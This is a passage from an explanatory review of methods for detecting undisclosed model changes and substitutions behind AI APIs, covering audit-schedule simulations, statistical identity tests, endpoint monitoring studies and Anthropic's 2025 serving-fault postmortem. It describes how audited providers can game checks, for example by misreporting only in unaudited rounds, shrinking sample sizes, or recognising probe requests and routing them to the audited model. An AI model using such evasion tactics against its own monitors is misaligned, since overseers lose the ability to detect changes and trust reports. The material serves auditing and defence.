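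Whether a schedule deters the provider depends on the provider's gain G from an undetected change and its loss L if caught. In Avenhaus's model, the provider complies if the probability of detection exceeds G/(G + L). A lender that would gain $100,000 and lose $400,000 complies if that probability is above 20%. If the change affects 1% of decisions, replaying 23 inputs would be enough to exceed 20%. In practice, few auditors will know G, and a provider may doubt that anyone will collect L.

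### Five audit policies in simulation

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a firm that reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of twelve rounds. The rounds stand for six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. The true figure starts at 0.5 and moves randomly by about 2 points a round. In an audited round, the auditor learns the true figure exactly and flags the report if

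| reported − true | > 1.96 × √[ reported × (1 − reported) / n ]

where n is the sample size the firm gives for its report, normally 1,000. The rule also has room for an extra fixed tolerance, which the main experiments set to zero.

The researchers compare five audit policies, with rounds numbered from 0:

- One audit, in round 5.
- Periodic audits, in rounds 2, 5, 8 and 11.
- Random audits, in four rounds drawn anew for each run.
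- Periodic audits that also flag any report with a sample below 500.
- Escalation, which audits rounds 4 and 8 but switches to every remaining round once it sees a gap above 4 points.

The firm follows one of five strategies. It can add 5 points to every report, add 5 points only in rounds without an audit, report the highest of five noisy estimates, or report figures that are two rounds old. In the fifth strategy, whenever the true figure is below 0.40, the firm adds 5 points and cuts its sample to 100. For that strategy, the table uses runs that start at 0.30, where it is active in every round. Each entry is the average round of detection over 30 runs. A run in which the auditor finds nothing counts as 12.

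| Firm's strategy | One audit | Periodic | Random | Periodic with minimum sample | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adds 5 points | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Highest of five estimates | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Figures two rounds old | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Adds 5 points only in unaudited rounds | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| Adds 5 points and cuts the sample | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |

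Random audits find the constant misreport after 1.3 rounds on average and periodic ones after 2.0, but this is weak evidence for random timing. The misreport begins in round 0 and every audit is certain to catch it, so the detection time depends only on when the first audit happens. Burnat and Davidson calculate an expected 1.6 rounds for random audits, so the 30 draws happened to detect it slightly earlier than expected. A periodic schedule that began in round 0 would have found the misreport immediately.

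The better evidence comes from runs in which the firm doesn't know the random audit dates. In the main runs it knows every audit date in advance, including the random ones, so a firm that misreports only in other rounds always escapes. With the random dates private, the researchers tried two replacement strategies. A firm that always misreported lasted 1.3 rounds on average, and one that guessed four audit rounds and was honest only in those lasted 2.1. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs.

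That perfect record is largely due to how often the firm misreports. The guessing firm misreports in eight of the twelve rounds, so it escapes only if it guesses all four audit rounds correctly, a 1 in 495 chance. A firm that misreported in just one round, chosen at random, would escape two times in three. Private dates are therefore much better at exposing a lasting change than a brief one.

### What a minimum sample and escalation add

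Even an audit in every round would not catch the firm that cuts its sample. For a reported figure of 0.5, the tolerance is 0.031 with a sample of 1,000 and 0.098 with a sample of 100, so a misreport of 0.05 goes undetected in the smaller sample. Requiring at least 500 people prevents this, because the tolerance is then at most 0.044 and the auditor automatically flags any smaller sample. However, this rule also flags an honest firm that serves only 300 people. An auditor that relies on a provider's logs or summary figures has this problem, unlike one that draws its own sample.

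In the runs without noise, an honest firm faces two audits under escalation, compared with four under the periodic policy. Against a constant misreport, escalation takes two rounds longer than periodic audits to find the problem, but then audits all of the last eight rounds. Because the simulated firm keeps misreporting after it is caught, this reduces the number of unaudited misreported rounds from eight to four.

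The firm can defeat the escalating policy in two ways. If it is honest in rounds 4 and 8, the auditor never sees a gap and never escalates, which leaves ten misreported rounds unchecked, two more than under the periodic policy. If it cuts its sample, the auditor sees a gap above 4 points and audits every later round, but each gap is within the wider tolerance, so none of the extra audits leads to a formal finding. When escalating, the auditor needs to collect better evidence as well as check more often. For example, after one mismatch in a daily replay of ten inputs, the lender's auditor could replay 1,000 more to estimate how many decisions have changed.

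The simulation applies to predictors only by analogy, because it models the figures a firm reports, not the versions of a model. The nearest equivalent of misreporting in unaudited rounds is restoring the audited version for each check. The simulation also leaves out data drift and errors in the auditor's own measurements. Burnat and Davidson chose the 5-point misreport and the tenfold cut in the sample because these values trigger the weaknesses they wanted to study, so the results don't show how common such behaviour is. Because the simulation has no payoffs, it can show that a strategy beats a policy but not that a firm would choose that strategy, which is the question inspection games address.

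### Checks triggered by events

Besides following a timetable, an auditor can check whenever something suggests that the predictor has changed, such as a new version label, a different output format, an announcement or a wave of user complaints like the one about Claude Code in the spring of 2026.

Event checks use inputs from the same budget as routine ones. Suppose the lender's auditor cuts its daily replay from ten inputs to seven and saves the other three. Over a year, that saves enough for three extra checks of 300 inputs each. If the auditor runs one on the day a version label changes, it has a 95% chance of finding a change in 1% of decisions, and the average delay for labelled changes falls from ten days to less than one. For changes without a new label, the delay rises to about 14 days. The plan therefore shortens the overall average delay if more than about a third of changes come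 with a new label, but lengthens it if the provider swaps models without changing the label.

An event check is also predictable. A provider that expects one whenever the label changes can publish the new label, keep serving the audited version until the check is over, and bring in the new model a week later. The auditor can counter this with a second check after a random, secret delay, which requires another 300 inputs.

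If half of the 300 inputs come from each group, an event check can also serve as a property test. The 300 inputs are just enough to detect a 5-point rise in the approval gap in the simple case described earlier, where every flip turns an approval in group B into a refusal.

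## Controlled experiments on known model changes

The schedules above assume that the power of each check is known. For a credit scorer, the auditor can calculate it from the share of decisions that changed. For a language model, it depends on how a particular change alters the text, so researchers can measure it only by making the change and running the test. They have done this with open models, whose parameters anyone can download and edit. Because they know which version is which, they can count both misses and false alarms.

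### How much an unchanged model varies

An unchanged language model can answer identical requests differently, both because it draws its words at random and because conditions on the servers vary.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how much outputs still vary when the model always picks the most probable word. They sent 100 chat prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The services' answers never matched the local ones exactly. Exact replay, which works for a credit scorer, would therefore wrongly flag every honest provider.

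One-word answers vary less than longer ones when a prompt is repeated. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for things like a random number or a colour, repeating each prompt three times at temperature zero. Within a single provider, the answers agreed for 90.4% of model-prompt combinations. Length probably explains much of the difference. If each token had a 1% chance of differing, a one-token answer would match 99% of the time and a 300-token answer only 5% of the time.

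### Comparing sampled answers

Model Equality Testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, applies maximum mean discrepancy to ordinary answers. In their main experiments the auditor does the following:

1. Pick 25 prompts, each a 100-character fragment of a Wikipedia article that the model has to continue.
2. Collect ten answers of up to 50 tokens to each prompt from the reference model and ten from the service, all at temperature 1.
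3. Compute the discrepancy for each prompt, using the kernel that counts matching tokens, and average it over the prompts.
4. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds 95% of the values that two sets of answers from the reference model produce.

Gao and colleagues used full-precision copies of five open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, as references. They compared each with versions stored at 16, 8 and 4 bits per parameter, and with a watermarked version, whose word choices carry a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-written. With ten answers per prompt, the median power across these changes was 77.4%. Power was much lower for the 16-bit version, the mildest change.

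Fine-tuning Llama-3 8B for one pass over 1,000 examples was enough to bring the test's power above 50%, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from an encyclopedia. An auditor therefore doesn't need to guess which subject the provider trained on. Complete replacements were easier to detect. Among 13 models, the test detected every swap in every trial except for pairs within the Llama family, where its power could fall to about 75%.

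Cai and colleagues got worse results from the same test. For smaller models that the provider had compressed to 8 bits, the test's power stayed below 20% and was often close to the 5% false-alarm rate. Power was higher for larger models, but fell to about 5% when the compressed version answered only a fifth of the requests. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Gao and colleagues, who found only the 16-bit version difficult to detect. An auditor mainly worried about 8-bit compression therefore cannot count on 77.4% power.

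### Averaging log probabilities

A model computes a probability for every possible next token, but sampled output shows the auditor only the token that was drawn. If a service returns log probabilities, the auditor can compare those instead. In what Chauvin and colleagues call log-probability tracking, the auditor sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token of output with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. The auditor does this ten times at the audit and ten times later, averages the values for each candidate token, and takes the mean absolute difference between the old and new averages. The auditor then uses a permutation test to decide whether to raise an alarm. Services return only the top 5 to 20 candidates, so if a token is missing from one response, the auditor fills in the lowest log probability in that response.

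Suppose the audited version gave the tokens "The" and "It" average log probabilities of −0.40 and −1.90, and today the averages are −0.43 and −1.81. The differences are 0.03 and 0.09, and the test statistic is 0.06. If single values vary by about 0.02 between requests, the difference between two averages of ten requests has a standard error of 0.009, so both shifts are clearly detectable. The probability of "The" has fallen from 67% to 65%. An auditor who saw only the words would need about 9,000 answers from each version to detect that fall with 80% power.

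The test works only if the reference sample contains the same server noise as later samples. In the laboratory, Chauvin and colleagues imitated a busy server by mixing their 16 test prompts with 48 random user prompts before computing the log probabilities. Longer prompts hardly improved detection. A single-letter prompt is probably enough because fine-tuning alters nearly all of a model's weights, and so changes its output for almost any input. The test examines only the first token, so it could miss a change that saves the provider money by making answers end sooner.

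### Prompts on which two answers are nearly tied

Most services return no log probabilities. In later work, Chauvin and colleagues recover some of the same sensitivity from output text alone by using "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the response.

A language model gives each candidate token a raw score, or logit. If only two tokens matter and g is the gap between their scores, then at temperature T

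probability of the first token = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

When two tokens tie, the gap g between their logits is zero and each comes up half the time. Suppose an update moves the gap to 0.01. At temperature 1, the first token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and confirming that shift with 80% power would take about 250,000 answers. At temperature 0.01, the probability rises to 73%, and confirming the shift takes about 27 answers. If the gap was already 1 before the update, the first token comes up almost every time at the low temperature both before and after, so the auditor can't detect the update.

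Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For two tokens, the detectability of a small update that moves the gap by δ is

signal-to-noise ratio² = δ² × p(1 − p) / T²

per answer, where p is the probability of the first token. At an exact tie p(1 − p) stays at one quarter, so the ratio grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Away from a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, much faster than T², and the ratio goes to zero.

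Exact ties between real-valued scores should almost never occur, but they appear in practice because computers round the scores and server noise tips near-ties either way. To find them, the auditor sends short random prompts to the service three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. A perfectly tied prompt passes this filter 75% of the time. Among 20,000 candidate prompts per model, the researchers found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs. OLMo 2 began every answer with the same token, so they used the second token instead.

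The auditor then samples each border input 50 times as a reference and returns later for a few more answers. Under the simplest rule, the auditor raises an alarm if any token appears in one sample but not in the other. This rule is unusable with only three new answers, because an evenly tied prompt gives the same answer three times in a row 25% of the time, and at least one of five such prompts does so 76% of the time. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the new and old token frequencies, averaged it over five prompts, and raised an alarm when the average exceeded a threshold. If the threshold were so high that an alarm required each of the five prompts to give a single answer all three times, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.1%. Hourly checks would still produce eight or nine false alarms a year, so the auditor would want to combine results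 over several hours.

### The TinyChange benchmark

Experiments that use only a few altered models cannot show how small a change a test can detect. Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark for this purpose. It produces 58 altered copies of a model in five ways, roughly doubling the change from each copy to the next:

- ordinary fine-tuning for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step (10 copies)
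- low-rank fine-tuning for the same numbers of steps (10 copies)
- removal of the smallest weights, from 0.1% of them to all (11 copies)
- removal of randomly chosen weights in the same proportions (11 copies)
- random noise added to every weight, from very faint to overwhelming (16 copies)

The training examples are real conversations with GPT-4. They resemble what the models already write, which should make the updates harder to detect. Applying the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters gave 290 altered copies, and 1,000 tests were run on each.

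The AUC summarizes the results. It is the area under the curve that plots a test's power against its false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold varies. It equals the probability that the test statistic is larger for a randomly chosen comparison with a changed model than for one between two samples from the unchanged model. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

The table includes a third method, in which the auditor asks 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra and compares the accuracy on each question. The costs are for a year of hourly requests at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Chauvin and colleagues give the first three yearly costs for one answer per prompt each hour, although a complete test needs ten answers per prompt. Their cost for border inputs is for complete checks. The other cost figures are conversions from these.

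| Method | AUC | One answer per prompt each hour | Complete check each hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking, 1 prompt | 0.915 | $0.14 | About $1.40 |
| Algebra questions, 100 prompts | 0.878 | $332 | About $3,300 |
| Model Equality Testing, 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 | About $1,500 |
| Border inputs, 5 prompts (separate experiment) | 0.90 | About $0.70 | $2.20 |

Compared on equal terms, border inputs cost about 1.5 times as much as log-probability tracking, although the published yearly figures suggest a ratio of 16. An auditor who spends $0.14 a year on log probabilities has to wait ten hours for ten new values.

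Log-probability tracking costs far less than the algebra questions, but its lead in AUC is within the margin of error. Its 95% interval is 0.864 to 0.958, and the interval for the algebra questions is 0.802 to 0.944. The difference is clearer for small changes. Log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 when 0.1% of the model's weights were removed, compared with 6% for the algebra questions and half for Model Equality Testing.

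The experiment with border inputs used nine models and included even smaller changes, so its AUC is not directly comparable with the others. In that experiment, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero had an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year. Border inputs still had an AUC of 0.87 when the change was one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

An average AUC doesn't show how a test's performance varies across the altered copies. A test that was perfect on 83% of them and no better than chance on the other 17% would also score 0.915. Almost two thirds of the copies have missing or noisy weights, and few providers would add random noise to a model on purpose. The benchmark contains no compressed models, altered system prompts or model swaps, which are the changes a provider would be most likely to make to cut costs or adjust behaviour. It measures sensitivity to small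 changes in the weights, and the tests could rank differently on other changes.

### Why low-rank fine-tuning is hardest to see

All the methods in the first comparison had difficulty detecting low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the model's weight matrices. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning can adjust a million numbers separately, while LoRA with rank 8, the setting in TinyChange, adjusts 16,000.

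Chauvin and colleagues measured how far LoRA and ordinary fine-tuning each moved the weights of the smallest Qwen model. After one step, LoRA had moved them about 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning had. LoRA took 256 steps to move them as far as ordinary fine-tuning did in one.

They explain this geometrically. Any update to a matrix is a sum of independent components with sizes σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and its overall size is the square root of σ₁² + σ₂² + … . An update of rank 8 can at best reproduce the eight largest components, so it is smaller than the full update. This is correct, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because even if a matrix had 1,000 components of equal size, keeping eight would make the update only about 11 times smaller. The gap is probably also due to the LoRA copies changing only the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate words to each other, and to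 how LoRA starts training. It normally sets one of the two thin matrices to zero, so their product grows slowly at first. That would fit the measurements, in which the gap between the two kinds of training narrowed from 3,000-fold after one step to 250-fold after 256.

### Ranking one answer among a hundred

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, wanted a test that a provider would find hard to recognise. Their auditor sends each prompt only once and takes the prompts from real conversations, so the audit looks like normal use. The repetition happens on the auditor's own computer, which must hold a copy of the audited model. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor does the following:

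1. Get one answer from the service and generate 100 answers with the local copy.
2. Score every answer by how unexpected its words are. The local copy ranks all possible next tokens at each position, and the score is the average logarithm of the rank of the token that was used. An answer with ranks 1, 1, 3 and 1 scores 0.27.
3. Record where the service's answer falls among the local ones. If it scores higher than 62 of the 100, its position is 0.62. Ties are broken at random.

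If the service runs the same model, the 100 positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. To check this, the auditor sorts them as r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₙ and computes the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ ]²

which compares each position with its place in a perfectly even spread. If the service's model chooses odder words than the audited version, the positions crowd towards 1 and ω² grows.

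Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that an altered model answered from 0 to 100% and averaged each test's power over that range. They also call this average an AUC, although it measures something different. A test that detects nothing scores 0.05, its false-alarm rate. For three open models compressed to 4 bits, the rank test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 and Model Equality Testing between 0.21 and 0.63, with 100 requests each. For hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules, the rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Both tests had difficulty detecting compression to 8 bits. The rank test scored 0.05 for two of the models and 0.13 for the third, and Model Equality Testing did little better, which supports the pessimistic results of Cai and colleagues.

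In the same experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained with LoRA at a learning rate 100 times higher than in TinyChange, using 32 examples per step instead of one. The rank test began to detect the change within the first pass through 500 examples. LoRA strong enough to change a model's behaviour may therefore not be especially hard to detect.

Both tests raised more false alarms than intended when there were legitimate differences in how a model was served. When an unchanged model ran on a different type of graphics processor, Model Equality Testing raised an alarm in 8 to 14% of trials and the rank test in 6 to 9%, instead of the intended 5%. On one commercial service, Model Equality Testing raised an alarm every time because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. Once the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

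### Testing against many honest configurations

A single reference is too narrow if honest providers serve the same model in different ways. Gao and colleagues partly addressed this by using two references, one at full precision and one at 16 bits, and raising an alarm only if the service differed from both. If the service matches either reference, the false-alarm rate stays within its limit, but requiring a difference from both somewhat reduces the test's statistical power.

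*API-TAIL*, which researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies published in October 2026, extends the idea to between 16 and 19 configurations. These cover different temperatures, cutoffs that exclude unlikely words, penalties for repetition, a default system prompt, and weights compressed to 8 or 4 bits. Zhu and colleagues counted such compression as substitution, so the same provider would get different results under the two papers' criteria.

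The method relies on a difference between honest settings and partial substitution. A higher temperature makes all the answers a little more surprising, while a substitute that handles 10% of requests adds a few answers that are very surprising. The auditor scores each answer with a local copy of the claimed model:

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. The expected total surprisal and its standard deviation are those for text that the claimed model itself would write. If an answer's total surprisal is 120, the expected total is 90 and the standard deviation is 8, then z is (120 − 90) / 8 = 3.75.

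The auditor next looks for the temperature at which the z scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This corrects for any shift that affects all the answers alike. The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3. To set a threshold for this count, the auditor simulates honest audits under every configuration, finds the count that each configuration exceeds at most 5% of the time, and uses the highest of these counts. For 200 answers, the thresholds were between 5 and 8.

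A substitute escapes detection when the number of atypical answers in the batch does not exceed the threshold. If a substitute writes 10% of a batch of 200 answers, about 20 come from it. With a threshold of 7, at least eight answers in the batch must look atypical for the test to detect the substitute, and a close relative of the claimed model may not produce that many atypical answers. The table gives the power for 200 requests, with short answers limited to 30 tokens and long ones to 400.

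| Claimed model and substitute | 5% substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, previous release, short answers | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| The same, long answers | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| The same, long answers, substitute from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, cheaper sibling, short answers | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| The same, long answers | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The second and third rows involve the same substitute model on two different servers, so detection depends on both the model and how the provider runs it. Models from other developers were much easier to detect. Across all 16 combinations of substitute and setting, the median power at 10% substitution was 99%.

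The researchers measured false alarms on 26 commercial endpoints that they had classified as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short test. The highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. Some endpoints could have been misclassified, but a hidden substitution would tend to raise the measured rate.

With the same list of honest configurations, the rank test and Model Equality Testing had no power against 10% substitution. Both react to a change of temperature much as they do to a different model, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging any honest temperature also misses the substitute. The comparison warrants some caution because neither test was designed for such a list and the company was evaluating its own method. The main comparison also gave Model Equality Testing only two answers per prompt, though a separate check with ten found no power either.

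The result depends on which settings the auditor lists as acceptable. If the list had left out penalties for repetition, the method would have flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of short-answer audits. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt triggered an alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. An auditor who wants to tolerate such a prompt has to obtain it and add it to the list.

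### Recognising a model by single words

Related work tries to identify which model is answering. Bruckner relies on language models being poor at giving random answers. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47. The test uses ten such questions in four languages, usually with 30 answers to each at temperature 1. The auditor compares the answer frequencies with those of a trusted reference.

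Bruckner reports an equal error rate of 7.3% with all 40 prompts. This means that, at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the test rejects 7.3% of endpoints that serve the claimed model and accepts 7.3% of those that serve another. With eight prompts, or about 120 one-word answers, the equal error rate was 10.6%. In a weekly check, a false-alarm rate of 7.3% would mean nearly four false alarms a year, so the auditor would need to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm and would therefore miss more swaps.

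Bruckner compared different models and altered none of them, so these figures apply to swaps. Methods that identify models well can fail completely on small changes. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers of a kind that had distinguished models from different families with about 98% accuracy. Their classifiers were about 50% accurate at distinguishing a model from its own 8-bit version, which is no better than guessing. Asking the models to identify themselves didn't help either. They usually gave the correct family name, but they gave the correct size or precision less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt could often make them misidentify themselves.

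*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests full and partial substitution among 16 models from ten families. It counts a rejection as a false positive when the endpoint runs the claimed model in the reference configuration. This standard is narrower than the one in *API-TAIL*, where honest endpoints may use settings unknown to the auditor.

### From a detected change to a harmful one

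In most of these experiments, the auditor's task is easier than it would be in practice. TinyChange has been run on models with at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Many leading commercial models also reason before they answer. If the service hides the reasoning, the auditor cannot see the first token the model produces. Both log-probability tracking and border inputs rely on that token. For a similar reason, Bruckner left out models whose reasoning cannot be switched off.

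The simulated providers were also mostly passive. In TinyChange, the altered model answers every request, and the auditor can freely send "x" ten times. A real provider could recognise such a request and pass it to the audited version. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a provider caught doing so would suffer more than one that had failed to announce an update. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary prompts, which are harder to single out, but they did not test their method against a provider that knew how it worked.

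Detecting a change doesn't show that it matters. A single step of fine-tuning on one ordinary conversation is enough to affect border inputs, but hardly any user would notice the difference. Cai and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of several models before and after compression to 8 bits. Llama-3-70B solved 35.6% of a set of mathematics problems both before and after. The smaller Llama-3-8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2%, although its score on a broad test of knowledge dropped by less than half a point. An identity test sensitive enough to detect both compressions would give the same result for each.

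## Monitoring and re-auditing of live services

Outside the laboratory, researchers see only that a service's answers have changed, and the provider rarely confirms that anything happened.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou introduced this kind of tracking before language models came into wide use. In 2022 they reported that a third of the machine-learning services they tested had shifted significantly. A year later they compared the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models that OpenAI served in March and June 2023. Facchini reports that they found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the March and June models were openly different versions, so the comparison shows how much an update can change, but not whether a model changes while its version name stays the same. The DailyBench project ran a benchmark on five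 language models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### An hourly record of 189 endpoints

Log-probability tracking needs only one token of output per request, which made a longer record affordable. In the second half of 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints run by ten providers, collecting more than 1.7 million responses over four months. Not every endpoint was available throughout, so the record covers 42.8 endpoint-years, an average of just under three months per endpoint.

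For each hour, they compared 24 consecutive responses with the 24 that followed. The test statistic was again the average shift in the tokens' log probabilities. They reported a change only if it met two conditions:

- The shift was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.
- The shift was greater than 1.0, which means that a typical token had become about 2.7 times more or less likely.

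This rule is very cautious, since shifts of a few hundredths can reveal a change in the laboratory. Chauvin and colleagues chose high thresholds because they had no confirmed changes to calibrate against and some endpoints were noisy, so their count leaves out most small changes.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint-year. The rate varied a lot between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint-year and Lambda had 1.9, while OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years. If changes occurred at random at the average rate on every endpoint, 58% of endpoints would change at least once in a year.

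Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues find this notable because users might expect such models to be more stable. The number is high partly because most of the endpoints served open models. The published totals suggest that OpenAI, xAI and Azure served the closed models and the other seven providers served the open ones. On that assumption, open models account for about 80% of the endpoints and changed 1.1 times per endpoint-year, compared with 0.27 for closed models. The difference is still large, but the rate for closed models is based on only three changes.

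Chauvin and colleagues had asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The monitoring also depended on which requests the providers accepted. On 24 September 2025, between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter began to reject requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output. OpenAI's own interface still accepted them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to stop monitors. An auditor could get around the restriction by asking for 16 tokens and ignoring all but the first. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, this would raise the annual cost of hourly requests from $0.14 to at most $1.72. An auditor who didn't notice the error messages would have a gap in the record from that hour on. If a provider stopped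 returning log probabilities altogether, the auditor would need a different test and a new reference sample.

### Eight changes in 23 days

Chauvin and colleagues later used border inputs to monitor endpoints, which does not require the endpoints to return log probabilities. They started with 93 endpoints and found at least one usable border input for 53 of them. Once a day for 23 days, they sent each of those 53 up to five border inputs, three times each.

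Their alarm rule used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new token frequencies. If a prompt used to produce two tokens equally often and now always produces one of them, the distance is 0.5. The rule reported a change when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four days. It would not report a three-day fault or a change in the first or last few days of the run.

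Eight endpoints met this condition, a rate of 2.4 changes per endpoint-year. That is nearly three times the rate in the hourly record, but with only eight events in a short run, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.0 to 4.7. The two runs also covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, so they don't show that changes became more frequent.

One of the eight alarms has a public explanation. On 29 January 2026, according to its changelog, the provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that two more alarms, for DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, reflect a similar swap, because Together had redirected that model to a newer version on 23 January. This is a guess, since Together's changelog doesn't record what other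 providers did.

### Alarms without confirmation

Across the two runs, Chauvin and colleagues report matching one of 45 suspected changes to a public record. The other 44 may also be real, since providers have no duty to list every update, but nobody outside the companies can say how many are. Without that information, researchers cannot measure the false-alarm rate in a field study. They cannot measure power either, because the data don't show changes that caused no alarm.

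Some real changes may also be trivial. On one endpoint in the hourly record, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it converts tokens to text. Two other changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been fewer separate events than alarms.

### Comparing endpoints with published weights

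For an open model, the auditor can compare an endpoint with the developer's published weights instead of with the endpoint's own past outputs. Gao and colleagues did this in the summer of 2024 for 31 endpoints from nine providers, with each endpoint serving one of four Llama models from Meta. They compared each endpoint with both the full-precision and the 16-bit weights, running the tests ten times at the 1% significance level. An endpoint failed if at least half of the runs rejected a match with both.

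Eleven endpoints failed, whereas fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance at a 1% false-alarm rate. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Eight failed on continuations of Wikipedia text, and the other three failed only on programming tasks or general instructions. Gao and colleagues gave those extra tasks only to the smaller models, so they may have missed deviations in the larger ones. Percy Liang, a member of the team, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say they did not share their results with any provider before publication.

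Some deviations were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the sample answers suggest that Perplexity's version mainly gave less varied text, which a provider can cause by changing how the model picks its words. Gao and colleagues had requested the standard temperature, so the difference affected users, but Perplexity may not have replaced the model. The study compared each endpoint with the weights only once, so it shows that a third of the endpoints differed from the expected model but not when they began to differ.

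*API-TAIL*, whose test accepts a wide range of honest settings, gives a milder picture of the market in 2026. On 23 of the 26 endpoints that its researchers had classified as ordinary and honest, the test raised an alarm in fewer than 1% of simulated audits, for both short and long answers. Since the test usually detects a substitute that answers a tenth of the requests, probably none of these 23 endpoints was diverting that many to one of the substitutes tested. In long answers, the exception is again the previous Qwen release on the developer's own platform.

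Among endpoints that openly used 4-bit weights, the alarm rate on long answers ranged from 2% to 53% for five Gemma endpoints and was zero for three Qwen endpoints. Some of the Gemma endpoints also ignored the requested temperature or added a system prompt, so compression may not be the only cause of their alarms.

The researchers created all the substitutions by mixing answers from different models, so their study does not estimate how common hidden substitution is. They cite two other studies from 2026 that document false claims about models and opaque routing among resellers. The contrast with the 11 failures in 2024 is not evidence that providers have become more honest, because Gao and colleagues counted any departure from Meta's weights and the requested settings, whereas *API-TAIL* was built to ignore many of these.

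### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Providers sometimes publish enough detail about faults in their services to show what a monitor would have had to detect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025.

1. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic corrected the routing logic on 4 September.
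2. On 25 August, a faulty configuration made some servers assign high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might find Thai characters in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
3. In the same week, new code for picking tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the processor. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Claude Haiku 3.5, suspected it in two other models, and reversed the change for the last of them on or after 12 September.

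Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its benchmarks had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often still reaches the right answer after an isolated mistake. The faults also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic posted a public incident report in September and announced on the 12th that it had found the causes.

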